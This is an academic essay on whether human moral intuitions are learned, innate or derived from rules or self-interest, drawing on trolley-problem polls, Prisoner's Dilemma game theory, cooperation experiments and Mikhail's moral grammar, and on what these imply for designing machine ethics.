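# Are Human Moral Intuitions Learned, and What Follows for Machine Ethics

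## What it means for a moral intuition to be learned, derived or innate

A moral intuition is a moral judgment that comes to mind quickly, without conscious reasoning from premises. People have such intuitions about cruelty, cheating, broken promises and much else, and usually cannot tell where they came from. Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, point out that people asked to explain such a judgment look for supporting arguments after the fact. Their explanations are therefore poor evidence of what produced it, and psychologists and philosophers have had to look for other evidence. An intuition may be learned from experience, derived from something else (moral principles, or the self-interest of rational agents), or innate. Some engineers want to build machines that make morally acceptable decisions themselves, and would like to know how people come to make theirs.

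Take one ordinary judgment. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. You are on a footbridge above the track beside a large stranger, and if you push him off, his body will stop the trolley: he dies and the five live. Most people think at once that pushing him would be wrong. The philosopher Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes putting the case to his undergraduate classes at the University of Michigan, who answered confidentially on keypads. About 75% said not to push. Yet about 80% approved of pulling a lever that sends the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it kills one worker instead of five. (He grants that these polls are not controlled experiments, but other researchers have found the same pattern many times.)

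### Four explanations of one judgment

People could derive the verdict from a general moral principle, such as that one must not use a person as a mere means. Pushing the stranger uses him, because his body stops the trolley, whereas the worker on the sidetrack dies as a side effect of saving the others. People answer within a second or two, so they would have to derive the verdict unconsciously, or someone must have derived it earlier and the conclusion survives as a habit. Evidence for such a derivation would be verdicts that change, even in unfamiliar cases, when and only when a feature the principle mentions changes. The mere-means principle does badly on this test, though a subtler one might do better. In a variant called Loop, the sidetrack bends back to the main line, and the trolley stops short of the five only because it hits a large worker on the loop. His body is as necessary to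 saving the five as the stranger's was, yet about 80% of Railton's students would pull the lever.

The premises might instead be facts about self-interest. People will avoid a man known for pushing strangers off bridges, and over a lifetime of dealings a purely selfish agent could do best by accepting limits on what he does to others. Hobbes, as Railton reads him, already saw that strangers can cooperate to mutual benefit if they are willing to make the first move and return favours. The modern version of the argument uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the judgment against pushing comes from self-interest, it should weaken when there is less prospect of a return, as when the victim cannot retaliate, the stranger will never be met again, or nobody is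 watching. If the judgment stays equally firm in all those conditions, that counts against self-interest as the present motive, though the judgment may have started as a useful policy and become a habit long ago.

An innate intuition is organised before the relevant experience, even if experience adjusts it later. It need not be present at birth. Haidt and Joseph compare moral intuitions with fears. People easily learn to fear snakes, but it is very hard to make them fear flowers, or even knives, because evolution prepared the mind for some associations and not others. They propose that people are similarly prepared to approve or disapprove of events that involve suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity or purity. A more ambitious proposal is an innate moral grammar, a set of rules for sorting acts that children bring to experience, much as some linguists think they bring a grammar for language.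 Learning some moral reactions much more easily than others would be evidence for innateness. So would judgments that young children could not have learned from experience, since some of the knowledge behind them would then have to be innate (an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus).

Calling the intuition learned means claiming that people acquire it from experience, through mechanisms that also serve other kinds of learning. Railton holds this view. He argues that infants spend months predicting what the people around them will do, and that good prediction requires a model of those people's goals, beliefs and intentions. Adults use a richer version of the model to imagine an act, its results, and what sort of person would do it. Two further cases bear on this view. In Beckon, you can stop the trolley by beckoning to a man across the track so that he steps into its path. You never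 touch him, and he is some distance away, yet 60% to 70% of the students say you should not beckon. In Wave, you wave the five workers off the track, and one bystander who sees the gesture steps onto the track and dies. In this case, 70% to 90% approve of waving.

Railton then asked how the students would feel about a roommate who had done these things. After a push from the footbridge, 70% to 80% would trust the roommate less and about 5% would trust the roommate more, although 25% to 30% had said that one should push. Answers about Beckon matched those about the footbridge, and answers about Wave matched those about the lever. This is suggestive about what the judgment tracks. It is less clear that it shows the judgment to be learned, since an innate detector of dangerous characters would give the same results. Evidence aimed at learning itself would be a judgment that changes when experience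 changes, or a demonstration that the experience people actually have is enough to produce it. Railton does have one finding about change. He asked whether programmers should make a self-driving car hit a wall, killing its passenger, to avoid running into five pedestrians, and over several years approval rose from 35% to 65%. (These were different students each year, so some of the rise may reflect who was in the room.)

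Trolley verdicts, by contrast, vary little across cultures and have held steady since the 1970s, while opinion on interracial marriage and women's roles has shifted enormously. This stability could be evidence of innateness, but Railton replies that the verdicts may be learned from experience nearly everyone has, whatever their society. Haidt and Joseph describe the disagreement more generally. Those who think morality is learned attribute similarities between cultures to similar problems, while those who think it is innate attribute differences to local variation on universal themes. Neither similarity nor difference can therefore settle the question alone. Everyone also accepts that some equipment for learning is innate. Haidt and Joseph call their own position a modified nativism, in which cultures construct virtues on top of prepared intuitions, and Railton's infants start out with curiosity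 and a default willingness to trust. The two sides disagree about whether any of the starting equipment is specifically moral.

### Rules, welfare weights and concern

The footbridge verdict is about an act, but a child growing up has more to acquire than verdicts about acts. There are moral rules, meaning represented prohibitions, permissions or duties such as "do not steal". There are also welfare weights. A welfare weight is a number for how much one agent counts another's welfare relative to its own. Suppose an agent values an outcome at

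own welfare + *w* × the other's welfare.

Suppose an agent gives another person's welfare a weight *w* relative to its own. A favour that lowers the agent's welfare by 2 and raises the other person's by 10 is then worth doing whenever *w* is above 0.2. At *w* = 1 the agent counts the other person equally with itself, at zero it is indifferent to them, and below zero it is malicious. Most people have a higher *w* for a daughter than for a colleague, and a higher one for a colleague than for a stranger abroad. A newcomer to a society can learn which weights are customary there.

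Moral concern is caring about another's welfare for its own sake, so that *w* is above zero even when no return is expected. The definition rules out an expected return because a shrewd egoist also behaves as though *w* were positive, as long as the other person can return the favor.

Someone can know every rule and have no concern at all. A home carer, for example, might know that taking money from patients is wrong, explain why, judge hard cases correctly and predict which lapses would outrage her colleagues. She might even know how far families expect her to put a patient's comfort ahead of her own convenience. Yet if she found cash in a drawer while alone with a patient whose memory had gone, she might pocket it without a qualm. Teaching her more about the rules or how people usually weigh these interests would not help, because the patient's loss does not matter to her.

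Theories of learning explain how a child comes to understand other people's welfare better than they explain how she comes to care about it. Representing people's needs and fears accurately helps her predict what they will do, so the need to predict could teach her a lot about their welfare. But this knowledge doesn't imply concern, since a swindler needs it as much as a nurse does. Railton, discussing how a machine might simulate other minds, mentions both modelling their inner states and giving intrinsic weight to their goals. These are separate operations, and his account of prediction bears mainly on the first. To explain the second, he relies on a disposition to cooperate by default, which he thinks is at work from an infant's early weeks. He may well be right, but this account treats something close to concern as part of what the learner starts with, so it doesn't explain how anyone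 would learn it.

### Reproducing a judgment and explaining it

A computer program that learns from examples may come to give the usual human answers to the footbridge, Loop, Beckon and Wave cases. This does not show that people acquired their judgments the same way, because a program with the answers typed in would give them too. To support the claim that people learned their judgments, a modeller has to train the program on the kind and amount of experience that people get, see whether it makes the mistakes children make as it learns, and check that it responds as people do when an experimenter changes the experience.

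Language models make the gap easy to see. Developers start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and have it predict the next word (or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each guess, they adjust the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. They then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds helpfully to requests. A model trained this way can produce excellent moral prose. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 such models, proposes the "moral ventriloquism" hypothesis, which holds that the later training gives models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that leads people to it. Some of the models gave sophisticated justifications for choices typical of a much less mature reasoner.

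Whether a moral judgment is correct is a separate question from how people came to hold it. People who thought interracial marriage wrong had presumably learned to think so, and had learned it thoroughly. Some psychologists attribute the footbridge verdict to an automatic recoil from using muscular force on someone. Railton observes that this would explain the judgment without doing much to justify it, and some writers have concluded that the verdict deserves less weight. Beckon, where nobody uses force, is a difficulty for the psychologists' explanation. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, repeat the old philosophical warning that the "ought" of ethics does not follow from the "is" of moral psychology. Whether human intuitions are nonetheless reliable is disputed.

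### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines whose own decisions are morally acceptable. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with how people use computers. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) uses driverless trains as its motivating case, because the software running a rail network could one day have to handle something like a trolley problem. Its more general reason is that engineers often cannot predict what a complex system will do in a new situation, so they cannot decide every answer in advance.

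The standard classification of designs for ethical machines, as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid, comes from Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005). Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues built on it in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines. The 2005 paper set the field the modest goal of building artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents, whether or not they care about anyone. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) rejects as unfeasible the more ambitious goal of building machines that share human values, partly because an autonomous moral agent might have values different from ours.

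In a top-down design, programmers choose an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's categorical imperative, and the program uses it to rank the machine's options. An advantage is that engineers can check such a program. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that they have long experience of verifying systems that reason with explicit symbols, and much less success with systems that learn from data. But Allen and colleagues object that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible acts, or none, and that the consequences of an act go on without limit, so no computer could add them up. Railton adds that a principle against harm does not itself settle what counts as harm in a given case. Applying it takes a lot of understanding, which seems to come only with experience.

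In a bottom-up design, the machine learns without written principles, either by trying out courses of action and receiving a reward for the praiseworthy ones or by learning from a collection of human verdicts. Delphi, the example in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), learned from 1.7 million annotations of everyday moral judgments. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, worried that learning was slow and that it was unclear what goal such a system should be learning towards. Speed is much less of an obstacle now, but the worry about the goal remains. Allen and colleagues also point out that bringing up children does not very reliably produce moral adults, which gives us little reason to expect better from training machines.

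Hybrids combine top-down and bottom-up methods. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes one in which researchers asked members of the public which features are morally relevant, then built the answers into an algorithm that matches kidney donors with patients. A hybrid can also learn how good or bad outcomes are and use an explicit theory to choose between them. Language models learn mostly from the bottom up, but some developers also write a "constitution", a list of principles the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that neither a purely top-down nor a purely bottom-up method suits these systems.

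The origin of human intuitions bears on which of these designs could work. If people derive their judgments from a few principles, programmers who found those principles could write them in and would have much of what they need. If the judgments depend on innate structure, a machine without that structure may never learn them from any number of examples, in which case someone would have to build the structure in. If people learn them with general-purpose mechanisms, a machine with comparable mechanisms and experience might learn them too, and Railton thinks machine ethics should pursue this approach. If people learn the rules but the concern behind them is innate, a bottom-up machine could end up like the carer, knowing the rules perfectly but indifferent. None of these inferences is strict, because a machine may acquire an ability in a way that no human did. Wallach even thought that computers,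 being free of emotion and prejudice, might in principle reason about morality better than people do.

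## Deriving morality from self-interest: the Prisoner's Dilemma

The derivation of morality with the fewest assumptions would start with agents who care only about themselves and show that they would still accept moral limits. These agents would need only the ability to work out what benefits them, not an inborn moral sense or a moral upbringing. Most attempts begin with the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is the simplest case in which self-interest leads people to an outcome they all dislike.

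### One round and many

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives your points, and the other player faces the same table.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. You do better by defecting in either case, so game theorists say that defection dominates. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs.

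The Prisoner's Dilemma is usually told as a story about two prisoners deciding whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a more everyday version. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each prefers the other's cap but would most like to have both. Each must decide separately whether to give up their cap. Bill is better off keeping his whatever Rose does, and the same is true for Rose, so they both keep their own caps even though both would prefer to trade.

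In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The colleagues sometimes cooperated. The mathematician John Nash commented that this did not make it irrational to defect in a game played only once, because a repeated game is a different game. He also described a strategy, now called grim, of cooperating until the other player defects and always defecting after that. Grim can sustain cooperation when nobody knows which round will be the last.

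Suppose that after every round there is a probability *d* of another. Two grim players cooperate throughout, so each can expect

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of

5 + *d* / (1 − *d*).

Cooperation is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so

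*d* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

At *d* = 0.9, a player can expect 30 points from cooperating and 14 from defecting. At *d* = 0.2, the totals are 3.75 and 5.25, so a self-interested player will defect. The threat to defect forever is believable because defecting is the best response to someone who will always defect. But if both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the beginning.

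In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers from several disciplines to submit computer programs for a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Every program played every other in matches of 200 rounds, according to ClassBuild's *The Shadow of Tomorrow*, a course on game theory. The winner was Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second, larger tournament, though the entrants knew how it had won the first. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it did well overall because it got many opponents to cooperate and none could exploit it for long.

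No strategy is best against every set of opponents, however. Among programs that always defect, you do best by always defecting too. Forgiveness can also be exploited. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which beats steady cooperation unless *d* is at least 2/3.

### Choosing dispositions and choosing partners

A selfish player in a repeated game has a reason to cooperate only while enough depends on future rounds. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier went further and tried to show that a rational person would keep a fair bargain even when they could gain by breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces his interest in the Prisoner's Dilemma to the fact that each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by their own.

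Gauthier asked which disposition it is rational to have before asking which act to choose. A "straightforward maximiser" defects whenever doing so is in their interest. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people who seem to be constrained maximisers too, and defects against everyone else. Whether it is rational to be a constrained maximiser depends on how well people can recognise each other's dispositions.

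In a population split equally between the two types, two constrained players might recognise each other, and so cooperate, 80% of the time, while a constrained player wrongly trusts a straightforward one 20% of the time. With the payoffs above, constrained players then average 1.7 points a round and straightforward players 1.4. If misplaced trust rises to 40%, straightforward players do better, averaging 1.8 points against 1.6 for constrained players. On this argument, whether morality is in a person's interest depends partly on how hard it is to fake a good character. A common objection is that Gauthier shows at most that it is in a person's interest to *become* someone who keeps bargains, because defecting still brings a higher payoff when the moment comes to keep one.

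Both arguments so far assume that you can't change partners, but in ordinary life you often can. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) base a theory of fairness on that option in *A mutualistic approach to morality*. One of their examples is the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger reef fish. A cleaner can cheat by eating its client's mucus instead, but the client then swims off to another cleaner. The cheat loses business even if the client has no desire to punish it.

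Human foragers also leave their groups. Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, people join and quit camps so easily that moving away is a normal way to end a quarrel. An ethnographer of the Chenchu, in India, reported that a man notorious for antisocial behaviour may find that no group will keep him for long.

Partner choice also predicts how people will share rewards. Suppose a joint project takes three units of effort from you and one from me. If you get less than three times what I get, you would do better to refuse and take a role like mine in three other projects. When people have equally good opportunities elsewhere, they should therefore settle on rewards in proportion to what each puts in, even if one is a tougher negotiator. This is close to an ordinary idea of fairness. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, can keep cooperation going but doesn't determine how to divide the proceeds.

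### Which norms survive, and who benefits

Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it also allows many other outcomes. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium (neither can gain by changing strategy alone), however likely another round is. The general result is called the folk theorem, and it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. Heller (2026) gives a version for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game can produce can be sustained by some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the 1 point they could secure by always defecting.

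In some of these equilibria, one rational player exploits another. Suppose I defect in every odd-numbered round and cooperate in the even ones, while you cooperate in all of them. I average 4 points a round and you average 1.5. If either of us departs from the pattern, we both defect forever. With a 0.9 chance of another round, the arrangement is stable, because you do better by putting up with it than by getting 1 point a round from mutual defection.

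In larger groups the threat is usually punishment by third parties. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) argues that such punishment can sustain any behaviour, not only cooperation. For example, a village might require everyone to wear an uncomfortable hat. Each villager loses 1 point a day by wearing it, but the neighbours fine anyone without a hat 5 points, and they also fine anyone who doesn't help with the fining. As long as a villager loses less by helping than by being fined, every villager does best to wear the hat and punish those who don't, though nobody gains from the hats. A ban on interracial marriage could survive in the same way.

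Self-interest also doesn't easily explain why anyone would start to punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing is a public service, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. Punishing people who don't punish raises the same problem again. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) offers a model in which punishment that leaves the punisher worse off can evolve even among people who meet only once. Part of the explanation is that when nearly everyone complies, punishers rarely have to act, so they are at little disadvantage. But explaining how people come to enforce a norm doesn't show whether the norm is good.

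Some theories try to narrow the choice. Gauthier added a theory of bargaining in which the parties minimize the largest proportional concession anyone must make. Resource-rational contractualism, a recent related approach, treats moral judgments as approximations of what such bargaining would produce, reached with less effort. Partner choice also narrows the options, but only where people have comparable alternatives, and the fair outcome that Baumard and colleagues derive depends on assuming this equality. They accept that people with nowhere else to go may have to take whatever a dominant partner offers, however unfair.

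Some of those affected by our choices have nothing to bargain with. A cow cannot retaliate against a farmer, people born in 2200 cannot refuse to deal with us, and a patient who has lost their memory cannot warn others about a thieving carer. Gauthier accepted that a morality founded on mutual advantage excludes animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the derivation, since cruelty to the helpless is one of the clearest cases of wrongdoing.

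A defender of deriving morality from self-interest can appeal to reputation. Someone who kicks a dog may lose friends because they wonder how he would treat them. Reputation protects the dog only while someone is watching, and only to the extent that cruelty to dogs predicts cruelty to partners.

Baumard and colleagues also compare everyday helping to a mutual insurance company, where all members pay in and only the unlucky draw money out. This model covers anyone who might have been the one in need, but it doesn't obviously cover those who could never have paid in. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, a commentary on their theory, supports the general approach but sees a gap here. He thinks an essential feature of human fairness is that people override merit to help the needy.

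### Putting concern into the payoffs

Even without these problems, the derivation would explain only conduct, not the motive behind it. A grim player could cooperate for thirty years without caring at all about the other player, and would defect tomorrow if told that tomorrow's round was the last. Baumard and colleagues compare such an agent to an intelligent sociopath, who may bargain, make concessions and be generous, but never gives anything up without expecting to gain more in return.

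Concern can certainly produce cooperation. Give each player a welfare weight *w* for the other, with points standing in for welfare. Then, in a single round:

- If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to you and defecting is worth 5 + 0*w*. Cooperating is at least as good when *w* ≥ 2/3.
- If the other defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. Cooperating is at least as good when *w* ≥ 1/4.

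If *w* is at least 2/3, you never do worse by cooperating, whatever the other player does, even without future rounds, punishment or reputation. (At exactly 2/3 you are indifferent if the other player cooperates, and above it cooperation is strictly better.) The threshold depends on the other player's move because cooperating with a cooperator loses you 2 points and gives the other player 3, whereas cooperating with a defector loses you 1 and gives the other player 4. With a weight between 1/4 and 2/3, you would want to cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, so moderate concern on both sides is not enough to make mutual cooperation stable in a single round.

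The game does not determine *w*. The table of points and the rule that players choose what they value most are the same for a saint and a sociopath. Whoever sets up the model has to supply the weight, just as researchers who train artificial agents on such games can add a share of the partner's reward to the agent's own. A player whose *w* starts at zero can work out when acting as though *w* were higher would earn more points, but that reasoning won't raise *w*.

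Concern for others does not eliminate Prisoner's Dilemmas either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same structure can arise whatever goals the players have. Two charity directors, each selflessly devoted to fighting a different disease, could ruin a shared fundraising appeal just as two self-interested people could.

### Testing whether players act from concern

Self-interest seems a poor explanation for cooperation with strangers in a single anonymous round, and many economists have concluded from such cooperation that most people care about others' payoffs. *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma* cites an average cooperation rate of 47% across 130 experiments with single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas.

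Much of the later work uses a group version called the public-goods game. In a typical design, each of four players gets 20 units of money and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each unit you contribute returns 0.4 to you and 0.4 to each of the other three. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32, but a player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything gets 44. Contributing a unit costs you a net 0.6 and gives the others 1.2 in total, so it makes sense if your welfare weight for them is at least 0.5.

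Experimenters often ask players to state in advance how much they would give for each amount the rest of the group might give. About 60% give more when the others do, and economists call them conditional cooperators. This tendency seems stable across games, since Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, found that conditional cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma also matched others' contributions more closely in a public-goods game. But people who consistently misunderstood such games would also appear to have a stable tendency.

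Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Stuart West and their collaborators tested this by replacing the other players with computers. In a 2016 experiment reported by ZME Science, participants knew that the computers would play at random and that no human would gain from what they gave. Even so, 50% (36 people) were conditional cooperators and only 21% (15 people) gave nothing. The proportions are similar when people play with other people.

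*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a larger experiment, in which 845 participants in Lausanne stated their contributions twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers. On average, they gave 34% of their money when grouped with humans and 30% when grouped with computers. The share who cooperated conditionally fell only from 76% to 69%. Only 7% matched the humans' contributions and gave the computers nothing, as a clear-headed, fair-minded person should.

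Confusion would also explain why contributions tend to fall over repeated rounds. The older explanation was that fair-minded players grow disillusioned with selfish ones. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, tested the two explanations by varying what 616 people saw after each of nine rounds. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% when players saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only what the others had given. The second decline was not significantly faster than the decline in groups that saw nothing.

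Only a quarter of the participants knew that the most profitable contribution doesn't depend on what others do. Asked about their motives, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves, 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12% chose helping the group even at their own expense. Burton-Chellew and West reached a similar conclusion about the decline in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, using data from 237 published games.

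The researchers also tested a variation, which they described in PsyPost, where helping the group was also the best way to make money. Players made mistakes just as often, but now their mistakes hurt both themselves and the group. Spite would be a strange explanation for those low contributions, so it is hard to be confident that kindness explains the high contributions in the standard game. In another version, people who put money into a "black box", with no mention of other players, contributed about as much as people in the standard game. Live Science noted that this doesn't rule out a social norm of generosity.

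Other experiments do find a difference between humans and machines. In *Impact of Short Social Training on Prosocial Behaviors*, 30 people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma itself cooperated 28% of the time with humans and 16% with computers. In the main study, 45 people cooperated 49% of the time with acquaintances and 18% with random individuals. Some of these differences may be strategic. *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* also found more cooperation with human partners, but some participants said they thought they could influence a human's later moves and not a computer's. In the study that cited the 47% average, however, people who knew they were playing a computer cooperated 60% of the time.

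Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* followed loan groups over several rounds of financial contributions. The contribution rate fell by an average of 0.64% a round within a loan cycle, then jumped by 4.24% when a new cycle began, even in groups that stayed together. People who had only learned that contributing doesn't pay would have no reason to start again. They may have hoped that others would contribute more this time, or wanted to repair their own reputations.

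*Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) found less cooperation at higher stakes on the British game show *Golden Balls*, where pairs of contestants play a single Prisoner's Dilemma for large sums. A fixed welfare weight *w* would not predict this, because multiplying every payoff by a hundred doesn't change the threshold for *w*. The result would follow if contestants cooperate to look decent on television, and looking decent is worth roughly the same to them whatever the prize.

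The experiments with computers seriously weaken the inference from cooperation to concern, but they are far from showing that people have no concern. Someone who gave strangers a weight of 0.3 would be fairly kind by most standards, yet would contribute nothing if they understood the public-goods game, because contributing only makes sense at a weight of 0.5 or more. The players were also mostly students playing with anonymous strangers for small sums, and most people care more about those they know.

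The Lausanne researchers raise the possibility that cooperation is so ingrained, by natural selection or by experience, that people cooperate even with computers. They reply that the same habit could explain how people play with other humans, so the games would still be a poor measure of what people want. That is a fair reply about measurement, but an ingrained habit of cooperating is also close to what we would expect a moral intuition to look like.

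### The evolutionary reply

Even if individuals don't calculate their way to morality, natural selection may have favored moral dispositions because they serve the individual's interests. Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that people should distrust anyone who is good only for calculated reasons, because the same calculation may lead that person to cheat when nobody is likely to find out. Baumard and colleagues develop the idea with two imaginary partners. Bob respects other people's interests when it suits him, and Ann does so because she thinks it matters. Both have spotless records, but Ann is the better partner because Bob will cheat when he eventually gets a chance to do it unseen.

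Bob could imitate Ann, but he would have to judge every time whether anyone might find out, and one mistake could ruin his reputation with the whole community. People are also good at noticing how others decide. In an experiment that Baumard and colleagues describe, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought best of him when he chose the boy quickly, and less of him when he deliberated for a long time, even if he ended up saving the boy. Railton's students made a similar judgment when they said how far they would trust a roommate who had pushed someone off a footbridge.

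If character shows in this way, the easiest way to seem trustworthy over a lifetime may be to be trustworthy. Baumard and colleagues suggest that partner choice first rewarded people who dealt fairly for selfish reasons, and that competition to be chosen then favoured people who valued fairness for its own sake. This is a good answer to the objection that self-interest explains only how people act and not their motives. The benefit to reproduction explains why people have the motive, even though they aren't pursuing that benefit, much as the benefits of eating explain why people feel hunger.

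Selection for good partners explains a motive somewhat narrower than moral concern. Baumard and colleagues distinguish fairness from valuing a particular person's welfare, since a fair person may give others their due without any special interest in how they fare. Someone could therefore be sincerely fair while giving no weight to others' welfare. Such selection also favours fairness towards possible partners, so it does not directly explain concern for cows or for people in 2200. That concern may be a by-product of dispositions that evolved for other reasons, or it may come from culture.

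The reply also leaves open how concern for others develops in an individual. Selection could have favoured infants who care about others from the start, infants who come to care about whoever looks after them, or infants who have no specifically moral capacities but reliably learn concern from an ordinary upbringing. All three would have been advantageous on average. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, argues that evolutionary reasoning cannot show that people have a specialised moral mechanism, and thinks general learning processes produce moral judgment. She may be wrong about the learning, but her first point seems right, because an advantage to our ancestors is compatible with several ways of developing concern. That advantage also does not explain why a carer who steals a confused patient's money lacks a concern that her colleagues have, since they share much the same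 ancestry.

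## Deriving verdicts from rules, and the argument that the rules are innate

People might derive their moral judgments from general rules rather than from self-interest, applying the rules so quickly that they don't notice. The legal scholar John Mikhail has worked out a detailed theory of this kind, and he thinks much of the system of rules is innate.

Mikhail models his theory on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. English speakers can immediately recognize any number of new sentences as ungrammatical. A finite brain cannot store a separate verdict on each one, so speakers must have a finite set of rules that generates the verdicts, even though most speakers couldn't state those rules. The philosopher John Rawls suggested that moral judgment works similarly. People can judge any number of unfamiliar acts, so, Mikhail argues, they too must have a grammar, a largely unconscious system of rules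 and concepts that produces their moral verdicts. Just as many fluent speakers can't describe the grammar they use, the principles people profess are poor evidence of what their moral grammar contains.

### From an act to a verdict

Rules alone do not produce a verdict, because the description of an act rarely includes the labels to which the rules apply. Nobody who tells the footbridge story adds that the push is a battery. Phelan, in *Elements of Moral Cognition*, a review of Mikhail's 2011 book of the same name, sets out the steps by which Mikhail thinks the mind gets from one to the other:

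1. Put the events in order of time.
2. Work out which events cause which.
3. Mark the effects as good or bad.
4. Work out what the agent intends, assuming good will unless there is evidence against it.
5. Identify any wrongs, such as battery or homicide, and decide whether each is an end, a means or a side effect.
6. Apply the moral rules to the result.

Verdicts in trolley cases follow mainly from two rules. The first prohibits intentional battery. *Any Animal Whatever* (Mikhail, 2013) takes its definition of harmful battery from American tort law, which requires a voluntary act, an intention to cause a harmful or offensive contact, and a harmful contact that results. The victim's consent and privileges such as self-defence are defences. Mikhail also writes the definition as a formula, with machine ethics in mind. The second rule, the principle of double effect, permits an otherwise wrongful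 act if the agent directly intends only the good effects, the good outweighs the bad, and no morally better option is available.

In Mikhail's version of the lever case, a bystander called Hank diverts the train, which saves five people and kills one man on the sidetrack. The five would survive even if the sidetrack were empty, so hitting the man doesn't help save them, and an observer who assumes Hank has good intentions treats the death as a side effect. Five lives outweigh one, and Hank has no better option. The principle of double effect therefore permits the act, and a large majority of participants agreed.

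In the footbridge case, Ian pushes the large man. The harm to the man is part of the only causal chain. Ian cannot save the five without the collision, so even a charitable observer has to treat the collision as his means of saving them. Mikhail counts three intentional batteries: touching the man, throwing him off the bridge and causing the train to hit him. Double effect does not excuse Ian, so the prohibition stands. Only 10% of participants judged the push permissible.

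The same analysis would explain why most of Railton's students rejected Beckon but approved of Wave. When you beckon a man into the trolley's path, the collision is your means of stopping the trolley, and the legal definition covers contact that a person causes indirectly. When a bystander steps onto the track because you waved at the workers, his death is a side effect.

Loop cases are harder for Mikhail's theory to explain. Ned can send the train onto a loop where it will hit a heavy man, whose body will slow it. Oscar can do the same, except that a heavy object behind the man will slow the train, so the man's death is a side effect. As the theory predicts, a majority (52%) judged Ned's act impermissible and a majority (62%) judged Oscar's permissible. But Mikhail treats the majority answer in each case as the considered judgment his theory has to explain, and Phelan objects that the two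 sets of answers are much too similar for that. The share who judged the act permissible differed by only about 14 percentage points, and speakers of a language rarely split this way over whether a sentence is grammatical. By contrast, about 80% of Railton's students would pull the lever in his version of Loop. The distinction between means and side effects seems to influence many people's judgments without determining everyone's.

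Phelan also finds the early steps less secure than the rules. Under Mikhail's provisional definition, a child who breaks a neighbour's window with his first hit at tee-ball has broken it knowingly. Mikhail avoids this problem by stipulating that the people in his trolley stories know the effects of their actions. The stipulation matters in a case where Victor throws a switch that drops the large man off the footbridge. Victor uses the man just as Ian does, yet 37% judged his act permissible. Mikhail can point out that Victor commits two batteries and Ian three, but Phelan doubts that ordinary observers think of Ian's touch as a separate battery that he knowingly commits.

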